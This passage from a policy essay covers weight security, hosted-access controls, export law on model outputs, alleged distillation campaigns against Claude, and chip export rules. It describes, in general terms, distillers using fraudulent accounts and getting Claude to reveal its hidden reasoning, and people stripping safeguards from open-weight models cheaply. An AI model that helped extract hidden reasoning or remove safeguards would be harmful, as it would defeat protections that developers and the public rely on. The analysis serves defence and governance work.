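| Who touched the weights | An unusual account reading or copying the file | A thief using a legitimate account, or a drive that someone removes by hand | Ordinary technology |
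| Which machines may hold them | An unregistered copy on a company machine | Any machine the company doesn't control | Ordinary technology within one company, patchy across several |
| What data left the network | A transfer big enough to contain the weights | Portable drives, and slow leaks hidden in normal traffic | In use at Anthropic, at least |
| Signed records of what a system ran | A different program or model from the one declared | Machines outside the scheme | Available for the software a machine loads, immature for a whole training run |

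Access logs are the most familiar of these, since banks and hospitals already use them to see who has opened a file. A log of access to weights would record the account, machine, time and action. Normally, only the automated accounts that load the model onto servers should need to read the whole file, so an engineer's account that read a terabyte of weights would stand out. An intruder who had taken over one of the automated accounts would be much harder to notice.

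An administrator might also alter the log to hide a theft. The company can guard against this by sending each entry immediately to a computer that the administrator doesn't control. It can also include a short digital fingerprint of each entry in the next one, so that changing an old entry changes every later fingerprint. An outside auditor who kept yesterday's fingerprint can tell whether anyone has rewritten the log since. But if the administrator switched off logging before copying the file, the auditor will find at most an unexplained gap.

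A register of machines makes the logs more useful because it shows the auditor where to look. Many developers rent computers, so cloud providers hold some of the evidence. Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that these providers already record which chips a customer used, for how long, and how much power and network capacity they took, because they need much of this for billing. An auditor could compare those records with the developer's own, much as the IAEA compares the sender's and receiver's records of a shipment. The main gap is that each provider sees only its own customers, and nobody sees what runs on privately owned machines. Gomes reports that free tools now let people run compressed open-weight models on consumer computers, so this gap is growing.

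Signed records depend less on the operator's honesty. The manufacturer puts a secret key in a chip. When the machine starts, the chip calculates a fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs it with the key. An auditor can check the signature and compare the fingerprint with that of the approved software. If the fingerprint also covers the weights, the auditor can confirm that this machine is running the declared model. Some commercial AI chips can already sign statements about their own software and settings. But a thief who runs the model on an ordinary machine won't produce a signed record.

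Proving what happened during months of training is harder. Ansari counts cryptographic proof of training among the least mature of the 20 methods he reviews. He expects the least mature methods to need 18 months to four years of development and about four more years to come into wide use. Until then, governments have to trust developers' figures. The European Union, the United States and Britain have all relied on developers to report how much computing they used in training, and Ansari found that none had an independent technical way to check.

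A cloud provider can roughly check a customer's workload from outside. In tests that Ansari describes, software identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, using signs such as power use and network traffic. This could expose a large undeclared training run. But nobody has systematically tested the method on customers who disguise their work, and it would not reveal the use of stolen weights.

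Ansari argues that governments should aim for equipment that reveals tampering, as the IAEA's seals do, because tamper-proof equipment is unrealistic. The same aim seems right for records. A broken seal doesn't show who entered a room or what they took, but it gives inspectors a reason to investigate.

### What inspectors can do with consent

The IAEA's experience in South Africa shows how much inspectors can learn from old records when their hosts cooperate. South Africa had secretly built nuclear weapons and dismantled them before it opened its facilities to full inspection. The IAEA then had to judge whether the country had declared all its enriched uranium. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, inspectors reconstructed almost 15 years of production from operating records. The figures did not balance at first, partly because the plant had kept poor records of its waste and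 had shut down frequently, once for as long as two years. After allowing for the shutdowns and checking that the records were authentic, the IAEA concluded that the declaration was probably correct.

An auditor could examine an AI developer's history in the same way, by interviewing engineers, comparing their accounts with the logs and asking about gaps. But the South African inspectors could check their estimate against a quantity of uranium, while an auditor who reconstructs every recorded access to a set of weights has no such total to check against.

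Inspection also works badly when inspectors see only what their hosts declare. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) found that the IAEA's older system, which focused on declared sites, repeatedly missed secret ones. Iraq came close to building a bomb despite regular inspections. The agency now has wider powers in states that accept an extra agreement, the Additional Protocol, and receives tips from national intelligence services. Baker found no known major failures of this stronger system, which is encouraging, but he also found very few known attempts to cheat under it.

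States can also withdraw their consent. The Hiroshima Report's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS* (2024) records that Iran began applying the Additional Protocol in January 2016 and stopped in February 2021, after the United States had left its nuclear deal with Iran. A state can also accept inspections but refuse particular inspectors. In the five years before Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq reportedly let in only Soviet and Hungarian inspectors. Outside testing of AI models in Britain is even easier to refuse, because the government's AI Security Institute tests them before release by agreement with their developers.

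Developers have reason to worry that inspectors might leak the secrets they are there to protect. Baker thinks governments can overcome such fears with careful preparation, since the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. The IAEA's staff must keep industrial secrets confidential, but confidentiality can also make it hard for outsiders to judge whether to trust the agency. The Office of Technology Assessment complained that the agency withheld even its general annual report on how well safeguards had worked.

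Outside auditors of an AI developer would also have to limit what they certify. When the IAEA finds no indications of diversion in a state, it reports that, and it accepts that absolute assurance is impossible. An auditor could similarly report finding no sign of copying in the logs of every machine on the company's register, but couldn't honestly certify that no other copy exists. That report would still be more credible than the company's own, provided the auditor could choose which records to examine and didn't depend on the company for future work.

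Finding a discrepancy may also achieve little if the auditor can't act on it. By 1994 a plutonium fuel plant at Tokai, Japan, had about 69 kg of plutonium unaccounted for. Its operator, Kurihara's employer, said the plutonium was stuck inside the equipment. IAEA inspectors wanted the company to cut the equipment open and measure what was inside, but it refused. According to Lyman, the company gave way only after the Nuclear Control Institute, a campaign group in Washington, made the discrepancy public. The company then spent $100 million cleaning and replacing equipment, and in November 1996 it announced that the unexplained amount was below 10 kg. An auditor who finds a gap in a developer's access logs will face the same difficulty unless they can publish the finding or take it to a regulator with the power to act.

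## Controlling a capability that is delivered as answers

A developer that keeps its model's weights private sends customers only answers, so it can inspect every use, refuse some of them, change the terms later, or withdraw the model. A chemical company cannot see what happens to a drum of chemicals after delivering it.

### A supplier that keeps the goods

Shevlane compares hosted access to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building. A provider can set the limits in the software or in its rules about customers. If it doesn't want a language model to diagnose illnesses, for example, it could remove medical text from the training data, or vet its customers and turn away those who plan to use the model for diagnosis. Vetting leaves the model's medical knowledge available for other purposes. Google's cloud service for facial recognition combined both methods. It recognised only a particular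 set of celebrities, and Google limited who could use it.

A hosting provider can check who a customer is, screen each question, screen the reply before sending it, and search its records afterwards. An odd question may make sense only after the customer asks another one days later, and the provider can still close the account then. Chemical inspectors, by contrast, have to rely on the firm's records between visits.

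Hosted access can also be less restrictive than keeping a model secret. Shevlane suggests that a provider could let outside researchers test a private model, or let customers make approved changes to it, without giving anyone the file. He accepts that this might give developers too much power, but says that governments could regulate access decisions or developers could leave them to another body. The US government's interventions of June 2026 suggest that such oversight is feasible.

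### A purchase limit and a query limit

Suppose a rule let each customer buy at most 100 kg of a listed chemical a year. Someone who wanted a tonne would have to buy the limit for ten years or recruit nine accomplices, and every delivery would go to an address that police could visit. The limit would also roughly cap the harm, because 100 kg makes about a tenth as much weapon material as a tonne.

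Suppose a provider allows each customer 100 questions a day. A criminal who wants to break into a hospital's network may need only one good answer. A security team that wants to check all the hospital's software may need thousands, so the limit obstructs the defenders first. Cutting the limit to ten a day would make the model nearly useless for office work and still wouldn't rule out the harmful answer. Query limits do slow misuse that needs volume, such as writing a million personalised scam messages.

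For most other misuse, the provider has to judge each request by its content, but a defender's request can look the same as an attacker's. To tell them apart, the provider needs to know who is asking and, if the request is about flaws in a program, whose code it is.

Some providers have started to check identities. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* reports that Anthropic now requires some users of Claude, its family of models, to show a government-issued identity document. Anthropic did not specify which uses trigger the check. Wider checks would have made the June order easier to obey, but they establish only who opened an account, and someone else may be using it. CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial* reports Anthropic's claim that resellers control hundreds of thousands of fraudulent accounts with false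 identities and stolen payment methods.

Monitoring each use also exposes customers' private information. A chemical supplier learns a customer's address, the quantity ordered and perhaps the purpose, whereas a model provider may be able to read an unsigned contract, unreleased source code or someone's account of their symptoms.

In 2026, Anthropic accused Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, of secretly forwarding some of its customers' requests to Claude and presenting the replies as Kimi's. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, some exchanges in the campaigns it uncovered contained sensitive information about individuals, multinational companies and people linked to governments. One forwarded request was for an analysis of surveillance video of a particular person, and Anthropic thought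 the user was affiliated with the Chinese army. Anthropic presented this as a warning about military use. The alleged forwarding would also have let Anthropic, an American company, read requests from people who had never chosen to deal with it.

A provider can reduce the intrusion by letting software screen the traffic and showing staff only the conversations it flags. The software will still flag some innocent conversations, and a law firm or a hospital may not accept that risk.

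### When the answer itself is controlled

Alan Rozenshtein suggests that a single answer might be controlled technology, which avoids the dispute over whether using a model counts as receiving the model. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that US law already covers some answers as controlled technology.

The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) control technical data about weapons and other defence articles. The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations control technology for the dual-use items on its list. Both define this information by what it is used for. Under ITAR, technical data includes any information needed to design, develop, produce or operate a defence article, whether an engineer or a machine wrote it.

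The article comes from the Law Reform Institute, an American organisation whose staff work on AI policy and export law. The institute tested models from four leading US developers with help from an expert who used to analyse items for the State Department to see whether ITAR covered them. The testers asked plain questions without trying to trick the models, and every model produced information that would probably count as ITAR technical data in at least one category of defence article. The testers didn't build anything from the answers, so the test doesn't show that the information was correct. Incorrect information might still look controlled to a lawyer even if a weapons engineer couldn't use it.

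Just Security treats the company that runs the model as the exporter, because the foreign user who receives the information can't also be its exporter. Civil liability for an illegal export doesn't depend on intent, so the company could be liable even if a user tricked the model into answering.

Both sets of rules exempt public information, but the exemption may not cover a model's answers, even though models learn largely from public text. A model may combine scattered facts into something nobody has published, and a reply to one person is hardly a publication. ITAR also recognises only certain ways of making information public, such as selling it in bookshops or putting it in public libraries. But the argument about scattered facts closely resembles the government's case against *The Progressive*, and a court might be just as uneasy about it now.

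Even if this reading of the law is right, companies could hardly comply with it. Export licensing depends on the exporter knowing what it is sending and to whom. An engineer who wants to email a drawing abroad can ask a specialist to classify it, look up the rules for the recipient and apply for a licence. A model has to answer within seconds, without information about the user's nationality. The same answer might need no licence for a Canadian in Canada, need one for a South African in the United States, and be forbidden for a Russian in Russia.

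Classifying the information usually takes an expert hours. Suppose a provider receives a million technical questions a day and sends one in a thousand to a lawyer, who needs only an hour for each. That is 1,000 hours of work a day, enough to occupy 125 lawyers working eight-hour days, and customers would still have to wait. The provider could instead refuse every question near a listed subject, but the lists cover much of aerospace and advanced manufacturing, so it would lose many legitimate users to foreign models.

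The rules can also obstruct safety work, as Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025) describe in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*. When an American company tests whether its model would help someone make a biological weapon, testers try to get dangerous answers out of the model and record what they find. Many of the best specialists are foreign, and showing them those results can be a deemed export.

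The Commerce Department's rules are fairly flexible. They require no licence to send certain biological technology to members of the Australia Group, 43 countries that cooperate against chemical and biological weapons. ITAR requires permission for almost any foreigner, and its exemptions for Canada, Britain and Australia exclude controlled information on biological agents. A first permit can take a month or more, while companies try to finish testing within weeks. OpenAI complained about this to the White House in October 2025 and asked for a general authorisation. The risk is that companies will test only with Americans or do less testing.

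Bloomfield and colleagues admit that the law also gives companies a reason to test, since a company that may be liable for its model's answers will want to know what they are. They propose an exemption for approved testers, with screened staff and records that officials can inspect. This would suit the existing rules well, because a testing team is a small group of known people. For the public, Just Security recommends concentrating on the most dangerous subjects and taking account of what foreign models can already do. Both proposals seem sensible. However, the articles are not independent readings of the law, because two of the three people behind the exemption also work at the Law Reform Institute. When Just Security published its article, neither department had issued authoritative guidance.

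### How much a novice gains from the answers

Licensing individual answers makes sense only if someone can use them. According to Bloomfield and colleagues, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all disclosed between June and August 2025 that their advanced models often showed more biological expertise than human experts. But the history of weapons programmes suggests that laboratory skill comes largely from practice. A model's high score on a written test does not show that someone reading its answers can do the laboratory work.

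In a randomised trial published in February 2026, researchers gave 153 novices a core sequence of laboratory procedures to complete. One group could use AI models from mid-2025 and the internet, while the other could use only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the sequence, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group.

Those percentages correspond to about four and five people. With so few successes, chance could hide a large effect in either direction, and a rough calculation can't rule out that AI nearly doubled the success rate. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant.

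The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers. It provides little evidence about trained biologists, who might need help with only one step, and none about hacking. Models have improved a great deal since, and nobody seems to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models. A government that relaxed its controls because of this trial would be relying on a null result from a small sample and old models.

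### Copying a model through its answers

A single answer rarely reveals much about the model that produced it, but distillation can use millions of answers to train an imitation. Companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. Distilling a competitor's model usually breaks the competitor's terms of use.

The replies are more useful for distillation if they include the model's reasoning, which it writes out before its final answer. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* quotes Anthropic as calling this reasoning the most valuable kind of data for distillation, because it lets the new model learn how to reach an answer as well as the answer itself. Cadena 3's *Informe de Anthropic revela ataques de destilación por parte de empresas chinas* reports that Anthropic normally shows users only a summary of the reasoning,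 but that distillers found ways to make Claude reveal the original.

Limits on outgoing data do little against this. If 16 million replies averaged five kilobytes each, or roughly 800 words, they would total 80 gigabytes, less than a tenth of the one-terabyte file of weights in the earlier example. They would also be sent as ordinary answers to paying customers.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies allegedly went through resellers. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillers' questions with those of unrelated customers.

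In September Anthropic made larger allegations, against at least seven Chinese companies, according to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026).

| Company | Alleged exchanges, February report | Alleged exchanges, September report |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
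| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Among the companies named |
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not named | Over 3.4 million, June and July |

All these figures are Anthropic's. The company says it identified those responsible for the February cases with high confidence, using internet addresses, details attached to the requests and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. It traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers. It also says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. The account is specific and plausible, but outsiders can't check most of it because the records are private. Anthropic also competes with these companies, and it used the February report to argue for limits on chip exports to China. Z.ai did not immediately respond when Reuters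 asked about Anthropic's later claims, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*.

Other accusers give the allegations some support. Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026) notes that OpenAI made the same accusation against DeepSeek in 2025. Semafor also reported that a White House memo of April 2026 accused China of "industrial-scale campaigns" to steal the capabilities of American models. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, the head of the White House science office said in July that Moonshot may have run a covert platform for large-scale distillation. Exame reported that on 8 September the FBI and two other US security agencies named six Chinese companies and said they had been mining American models systematically since 2024. The agencies may have relied partly on what the American companies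 told them, so the evidence is not wholly independent.

The growth from 16 million exchanges to 151 million for Alibaba alone could reflect more distillation, better detection or both.

### What distillation transfers

Someone who steals the weights has the whole model, while a distiller gets only what its questions draw out. The distiller also needs a reasonably good model of its own and the chips to train it. According to Anthropic, the three companies it accused in February concentrated on coding, the use of software tools and multi-step reasoning, where they thought Claude was strongest. Claude's ability in subjects they never asked about would transfer poorly, if at all.

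Distillers must also send thousands or millions of requests, and they must return whenever a provider releases a new model, as MiniMax allegedly did. This gives the provider many chances to spot a pattern. In that respect, distillation is closer to repeatedly stealing a chemical than to stealing a file.

Answers can convey some know-how as well. Infobae reports Anthropic's claim that Alibaba also used Claude to develop its training systems and to research model design. A customer that asks for help with a failing training run gets some expertise that stolen weights would not provide.

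Safeguards are less likely than capabilities to transfer. A new model trained on Claude's refusals might learn to refuse too, but distillers choose which replies to keep and can leave the refusals out. Anthropic expects most distilled models to lose such protections. It has a commercial interest in saying so, but its reasoning seems sound. The problem becomes permanent if the distiller publishes its model's weights.

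The most worrying example is GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Zhipu. According to a November 2026 report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House committee on China, the US standards agency NIST identified it as the open-weight model with the strongest hacking abilities so far. The report adds that in September an American developer found GLM-5.3 about as good at building complete exploits as Mythos Preview, which had been judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. It also says that anyone can remove GLM-5.3's safeguards for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

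It's much less clear how much of this ability came from distillation. Anthropic says that Zhipu distilled hacking skills from American models while developing GLM-5.3, but also that Zhipu gave up on Claude Fable 5 because the safeguards spoiled its results, and switched to an older Claude model and one from another laboratory. If so, GLM-5.3's skill came from some mixture of weaker models and Zhipu's own work. Somebody would have to train the same model with and without the distilled replies to measure how much they contributed, since that can't be worked out from the number of exchanges.

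Anthropic argued in February that rapid progress at Chinese laboratories depended "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. The House report's table of contents makes a similar claim about "much" of that progress. Both claims may be right, but neither follows from evidence that distillation took place.

### What stronger defences achieved

Limiting how many questions each account can ask is more useful against distillation than against a single harmful answer. At its peak, Alibaba's alleged campaign involved nearly 3 million exchanges a day through about 3,500 accounts, or roughly 860 per account. A cap of 100 a day per account would have cut that by almost 90%. To keep the same rate, Alibaba would have needed about 30,000 accounts, which the resellers that Anthropic describes could supply. The provider therefore has to detect that thousands of accounts belong to the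 same campaign. Alibaba's accounts could allegedly be linked because they all used the same fixed instruction.

In October Anthropic announced stronger defences, which mainly protect Claude's reasoning. It now uses software to look for attempts to extract that reasoning, and makes it harder to move reasoning from one account to another. It also bans accounts, sometimes less than two hours after a campaign begins, and tightens limits on users who keep trying. Since 24 September it has charged for some of the requests it blocks, so that failed attempts cost the distiller money.

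Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) says "early evidence" suggests that distillers collect around 90 to 99% less data. If the same cut applied to Alibaba's 151 million exchanges, a 99% reduction would leave about 1.5 million, while a 90% reduction would leave about 15 million, nearly as many as in all the cases Anthropic reported in February combined. Anthropic's figure concerns reasoning text, so a distiller could still collect final answers, which are less valuable but still useful.

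Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* notes that the results rest on internal evaluations. Anthropic can also measure only the campaigns it detects, so a distiller that passed for an ordinary customer would make the figures look better. Anthropic says it doesn't know how long the defences will last. According to CNN Chile, the company expects distillers to keep adapting and expects to keep responding, but has not yet seen a very sophisticated, persistent attempt to get round the defences.

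The defences also harm honest customers. Anthropic says its software wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests, but that could still mean almost 10,000 in every 10 million. Clubic notes that some customers may have to pay for these blocked requests. Some software developers had to change their products to fit the new restrictions. Anthropic says it gave up significant revenue by refusing distillers' business, which a less profitable company might not do.

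If one company blocks distillers, they may move to another provider. Anthropic says that distillers spread their requests across its own service, other companies' clouds and rival providers. Zhipu, for example, allegedly switched to another laboratory's model. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google therefore began sharing information about distillation, much as chemical suppliers might warn one another about a suspicious buyer.

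### Penalties for distillation

Governments can try to punish distillers that providers fail to stop. The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms* described a draft bill from April 2026, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. It would have the US government identify organisations in China and Russia that improperly copy American models through their answers. The government would then consider sanctioning these organisations or adding them to the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts exports to listed companies. A House committee report from the same period went further and asked Congress to have the Commerce Department treat such copying as industrial espionage.

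Congress had evidently not settled the matter by November, when the two House committees published their report discussing GLM-5.3 and still recommended imposing costs on "illicit extraction." According to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, they also want to ban Chinese models from federal systems and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. Such bans would reduce the distillers' sales but leave them free to copy. The committees also found that American companies already rely on some of these models. Airbnb uses Alibaba's for customer support, and Anysphere built the main model for its Cursor programming tool on one from Moonshot.

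Zhipu's case suggests that putting a company on the Entity List does little by itself to prevent distillation. Zhipu was already on the list, and Anthropic refused to sell Claude in China, yet Zhipu allegedly obtained millions of Claude's replies through fraudulent accounts. Broader sanctions could hurt a company more by cutting it off from foreign customers and banks.

A distiller also needs advanced chips to train a model on the replies it collects. Anthropic therefore presents distillation as a further reason to restrict chip exports, since a company can open another account under a false name far more easily than it can obtain another data centre.

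## Controlling the chips instead of the model

Nuclear controls focus on plutonium and enriched uranium partly because bomb designs spread despite attempts to keep them secret. A country with a stolen design still needs the material, and making it requires industrial facilities that inspectors can find. Some researchers propose a similar strategy for AI. If governments can't stop a model file from spreading, they could control compute, the processing capacity that developers need to train and run models, which comes mainly from specialised chips.

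### Why chips are easier to control than files

Sastry, Heim and colleagues argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that compute is a good point of control because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and its supply chain is concentrated.

Compute is detectable because training a leading model takes so many chips in one place. The largest AI computers of early 2024 contained tens of thousands of chips and drew as much power as tens of thousands of American homes. They sat in data centres the size of several football fields, which cost up to several billion dollars and needed permits and cooling equipment. An owner could try to hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, although nobody had shown that this would work for an AI supercomputer. An inspector also can't tell what the computers are doing just by finding the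 building.

Chips are excludable because whoever holds one can cut off everyone else's access to it. Hackers who take over a data centre lose access once its owner notices and shuts them out, but they keep any model weights they have copied.

Officials can count chips and add up their speed, memory and network capacity. An engineer's talent also matters to an AI project, but nobody can measure it in comparable units.

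The supply chain is the most unusual of the four. In 2020 the Taiwanese company TSMC had about 90% of the contract market for making the most advanced chips. It depended on machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, knew how to make. Nvidia designed more than 90% of the processors that data centres used for AI. By comparison, each dual-use good that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

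Chip controls can also leave most people unaffected. Sastry and colleagues estimate that only about one in 400,000 chips produced in 2022 was a data-centre AI chip, so a regulator could ignore phones, cars and home computers. They rate trained models as much less suitable for control than compute, with low scores for detectability and quantifiability. Models score high only for concentration, because few companies can train a leading model.

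These advantages are not permanent. Export controls give China a strong reason to build its own supply chain, and companies that can't buy the best chips can try to use more of the older ones instead. Engineers may also learn to spread a training run over many small sites, which would be much harder to spot than one large site.

### Enriching uranium and training a model

Sastry and colleagues compare training AI models with enriching uranium. Mines produce ore, processors turn it into yellowcake, a concentrated powder, and enrichment plants turn that into reactor fuel or, with further enrichment, material for bombs. Similarly, factories turn raw materials into chips, and developers use the chips to train models that may or may not be dangerous. Both processes are slow and expensive, and officials can monitor them at several points. Officials track uranium with serial numbers, seals, inspections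 and satellite pictures, and could track advanced chips in some of the same ways.

The comparison between chips and uranium is loose. Chips are more like centrifuges, since they process data as centrifuges process uranium, and a data centre corresponds to an enrichment plant. It is also easier to guess why somebody wants highly enriched uranium than why they want a capable model.

A more serious difference is that chips do not become part of the model, as uranium becomes part of a bomb. A country that cannot get fissile material cannot build a bomb. But once a developer has trained a model, a single leak of the weights could let people anywhere skip the training, which is the step that chip controls restrict most. Sastry and colleagues call this a significant limit on the comparison.

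The computing needed to reach a given level of AI performance falls every year because researchers find better algorithms, whereas the plutonium needed for a bomb depends mainly on physics and changes slowly. Specialised models may also need little computing to begin with. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took less than 10^23 operations to train, about a hundredth as much as general models like GPT-4. A biological model trained with that little computing could be dangerous and still fall outside a rule designed for the largest training runs.

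### The hardware needed to run a copy

Stolen weights are useless without chips to run them, as people who favour chip controls can point out in reply, but how many chips a thief needs depends on what the thief wants to do.

The weights of the one-trillion-parameter model from the earlier example take up 1,000 gigabytes, so holding them requires at least 13 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Such chips usually come in servers of eight, so the operator would need two servers. Together these provide 1,280 gigabytes, which leaves 280 gigabytes for the conversations in progress.

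Sastry and colleagues used an estimate of about $5.60 an hour for renting Nvidia's H100, a chip of this kind, under a long-term commitment. At that price, renting 16 chips would cost about $90 an hour, or $65,000 a month.

Those 16 chips might serve 30,000 people who each wanted ten pages a day and spread their requests evenly. Models generate text in tokens, each about three-quarters of a word, and producing one takes roughly two operations per parameter, or two trillion for this model. An H100 can perform about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. At 30% of that rate, the two servers would produce nearly 2,400 tokens a second, or more than six million words an hour. Actual services could need more chips, because they must also process long questions and handle busy periods, or fewer, because many models use only some of their parameters for each token.

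| User | Chips needed for this model | Would chip controls stop them? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone with only a home computer | At least 13 | Yes, unless they rent |
| A criminal group that wants a few exploits | 16, for some hours | Probably not, at about $90 an hour |
| A company with a million users | About 520 | Only if it can neither buy nor rent them |
| A company with 360 million users | Nearly 190,000 | Quite possibly |
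| A major state's intelligence service | 16 or more | Probably not |

Chip controls therefore limit how widely someone can offer a stolen model much better than they limit who can use it. They might keep a foreign company from competing with the largest chatbots, or limit a criminal group that wanted to run thousands of automated attacks at once, but they offer little protection against someone who needs only one good exploit or one useful answer about a pathogen. Sastry and colleagues accept that running a single copy may take "perhaps only a few dozen chips" and that officials would find it extremely difficult to detect those computers.

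Compression weakens the hardware barrier further. If the model were shrunk to half a terabyte, it would fit on one eight-chip server with 140 gigabytes to spare, and the rent would halve to about $45 an hour. A distilled model could be much smaller. One with 70 billion parameters, stored at half a byte each, would need only 35 gigabytes, so a single chip could run it. Modifying a small model can also be cheap. Sastry and colleagues cite researchers who removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one chip and $200.

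Hardware also gets cheaper. According to the cited estimates, the amount of computing a dollar buys doubles every two to two and a half years. If that continues and rental prices fall at the same rate, the $90 hour will cost about $22 in four or five years, even without compression.

For these reasons, Sastry and colleagues recommend controls only on computing at industrial scale and acknowledge that small models will need other policies. Their case is stronger for the most advanced models. As long as more computing keeps producing better models, the best ones will probably come from a few companies with enormous data centres, and a government can find those companies before they finish training them.

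### Renting a chip in another country

Chips are physical goods, but renting them out creates the same problem as hosted access to a model, because customers can use them without receiving them. The customer may be a criminal group paying by the hour or a company renting thousands of chips. A company in Shenzhen, for example, can send its program and data to a data centre in Malaysia and get back a trained model. The chips stay where the exporter delivered them, so customs officers have nothing to stop.

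US rules dealt with chip ownership long before they clearly dealt with chip rental. Sellers needed a licence to supply advanced chips to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in China, even if the chips were going to another country. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, reported in June that this requirement was still in force. But BIS advised in 2009 and 2014 that supplying computing capacity fell outside its export rules, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

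Chinese companies appear to have made good use of this. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand joined the top ten importers of AI chips as the United States tightened its controls on China. Data centres there could rent time on the chips to Chinese customers, and some of the chips were probably smuggled into China.

### The rule of 16 November 2026

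The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a rule on 16 November 2026, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, that tries to close the rental route. It requires a licence to export or re-export advanced chips, or to transfer them within a foreign country. The requirement applies if the supplier knows that the chips are going to a data centre that provides a "significant volume" of computing power to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or one of the 22 countries under a US arms embargo, which include China, Russia and Iran. BIS will judge applications case by case.

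The rule also applies after the sale. A data centre in Malaysia that bought its chips for local customers needs a licence if it later starts providing that much computing to a Chinese company. If the centre was already doing so before the rule appeared, it has 90 days from 19 November, when the rule took effect, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". That deadline is 17 February 2027. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January, according to Morrison Foerster, and could still change the details.

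Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with a US headquarters or parent are exempt if the required reports are filed. The same document repealed the AI Diffusion Rule's entry for model weights, ending the government's control on them.

BIS sets the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's score is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. For the H100 that is about 990 × 16 = 15,840, or 15,832 by National Law Review's more exact figure. A data centre would cross the threshold when it provided 758 H100s, or 95 servers of eight. With Nvidia's newer chips, 334 B200s or 223 B300s would be enough.

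The limit makes it much harder for a Chinese company to train a leading model from scratch, but hardly hinders it from running a stolen one. If the company rented 757 H100s, one below the limit, and trained at 30% of their peak speed, it would take about 2.8 years to match the estimated 2 × 10^25 operations used to train GPT-4, and about 14 years to reach 10^26. The same chips could run 47 copies of the one-trillion-parameter model, enough for about 1.4 million light users on the earlier assumptions.

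Limits on volume work better for training than for questions to a chatbot, because 1% of a training run doesn't produce a usable model. Data centres also have to track each customer's computing use so they can bill for it.

A company could still try to split its work by renting 700 chips from each of ten unconnected data centres and running copies of a model at all of them. It would struggle to train one large model that way, because the chips have to exchange results constantly. BIS expected operators to divide their sites on paper, so the rule adds together data centres that share work over a network.

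A company in a restricted country could also rent chips through an intermediary. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the rule covers customers that train or provide models for companies in the restricted countries, so a Singaporean start-up can't simply rent the chips for a Chinese one. Suppliers must get information about how the data centre checks its customers and who owns them. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS will presume that the supplier knew of a banned use unless the supplier resolves the doubt. This partly corrects a weakness of older end-use controls, which could reward suppliers for not asking questions.

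The licence requirement still has gaps. It exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose what shoppers and social media users see. BIS considers them less dangerous, but the same chips could train a language model, so somebody has to check that customers who claim the exemption are using it honestly. The rule also doesn't cover chips in the United States, because they haven't been exported, so it doesn't apply to a Chinese company that rents computing in Virginia.

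BIS may also have to defend the rule in court. The agency now says that its 2023 restrictions covered some rentals all along, namely those in data centres used mainly by companies from restricted countries. That is hard to reconcile with its earlier advice or its support for the Remote Access Security Act, and Morrison Foerster calls such claims contestable. The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. WilmerHale takes this unusual wording as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue the rule.

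Even so, the United States has more power over the operator of a foreign data centre than it had over people who downloaded PGP. The operator will want new chips in a few years, and for now most of the best ones depend on American technology, so BIS can block their sale. It also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter licensing. That threat would weaken if China began to export comparable chips.

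### Smuggled chips and licensed ones

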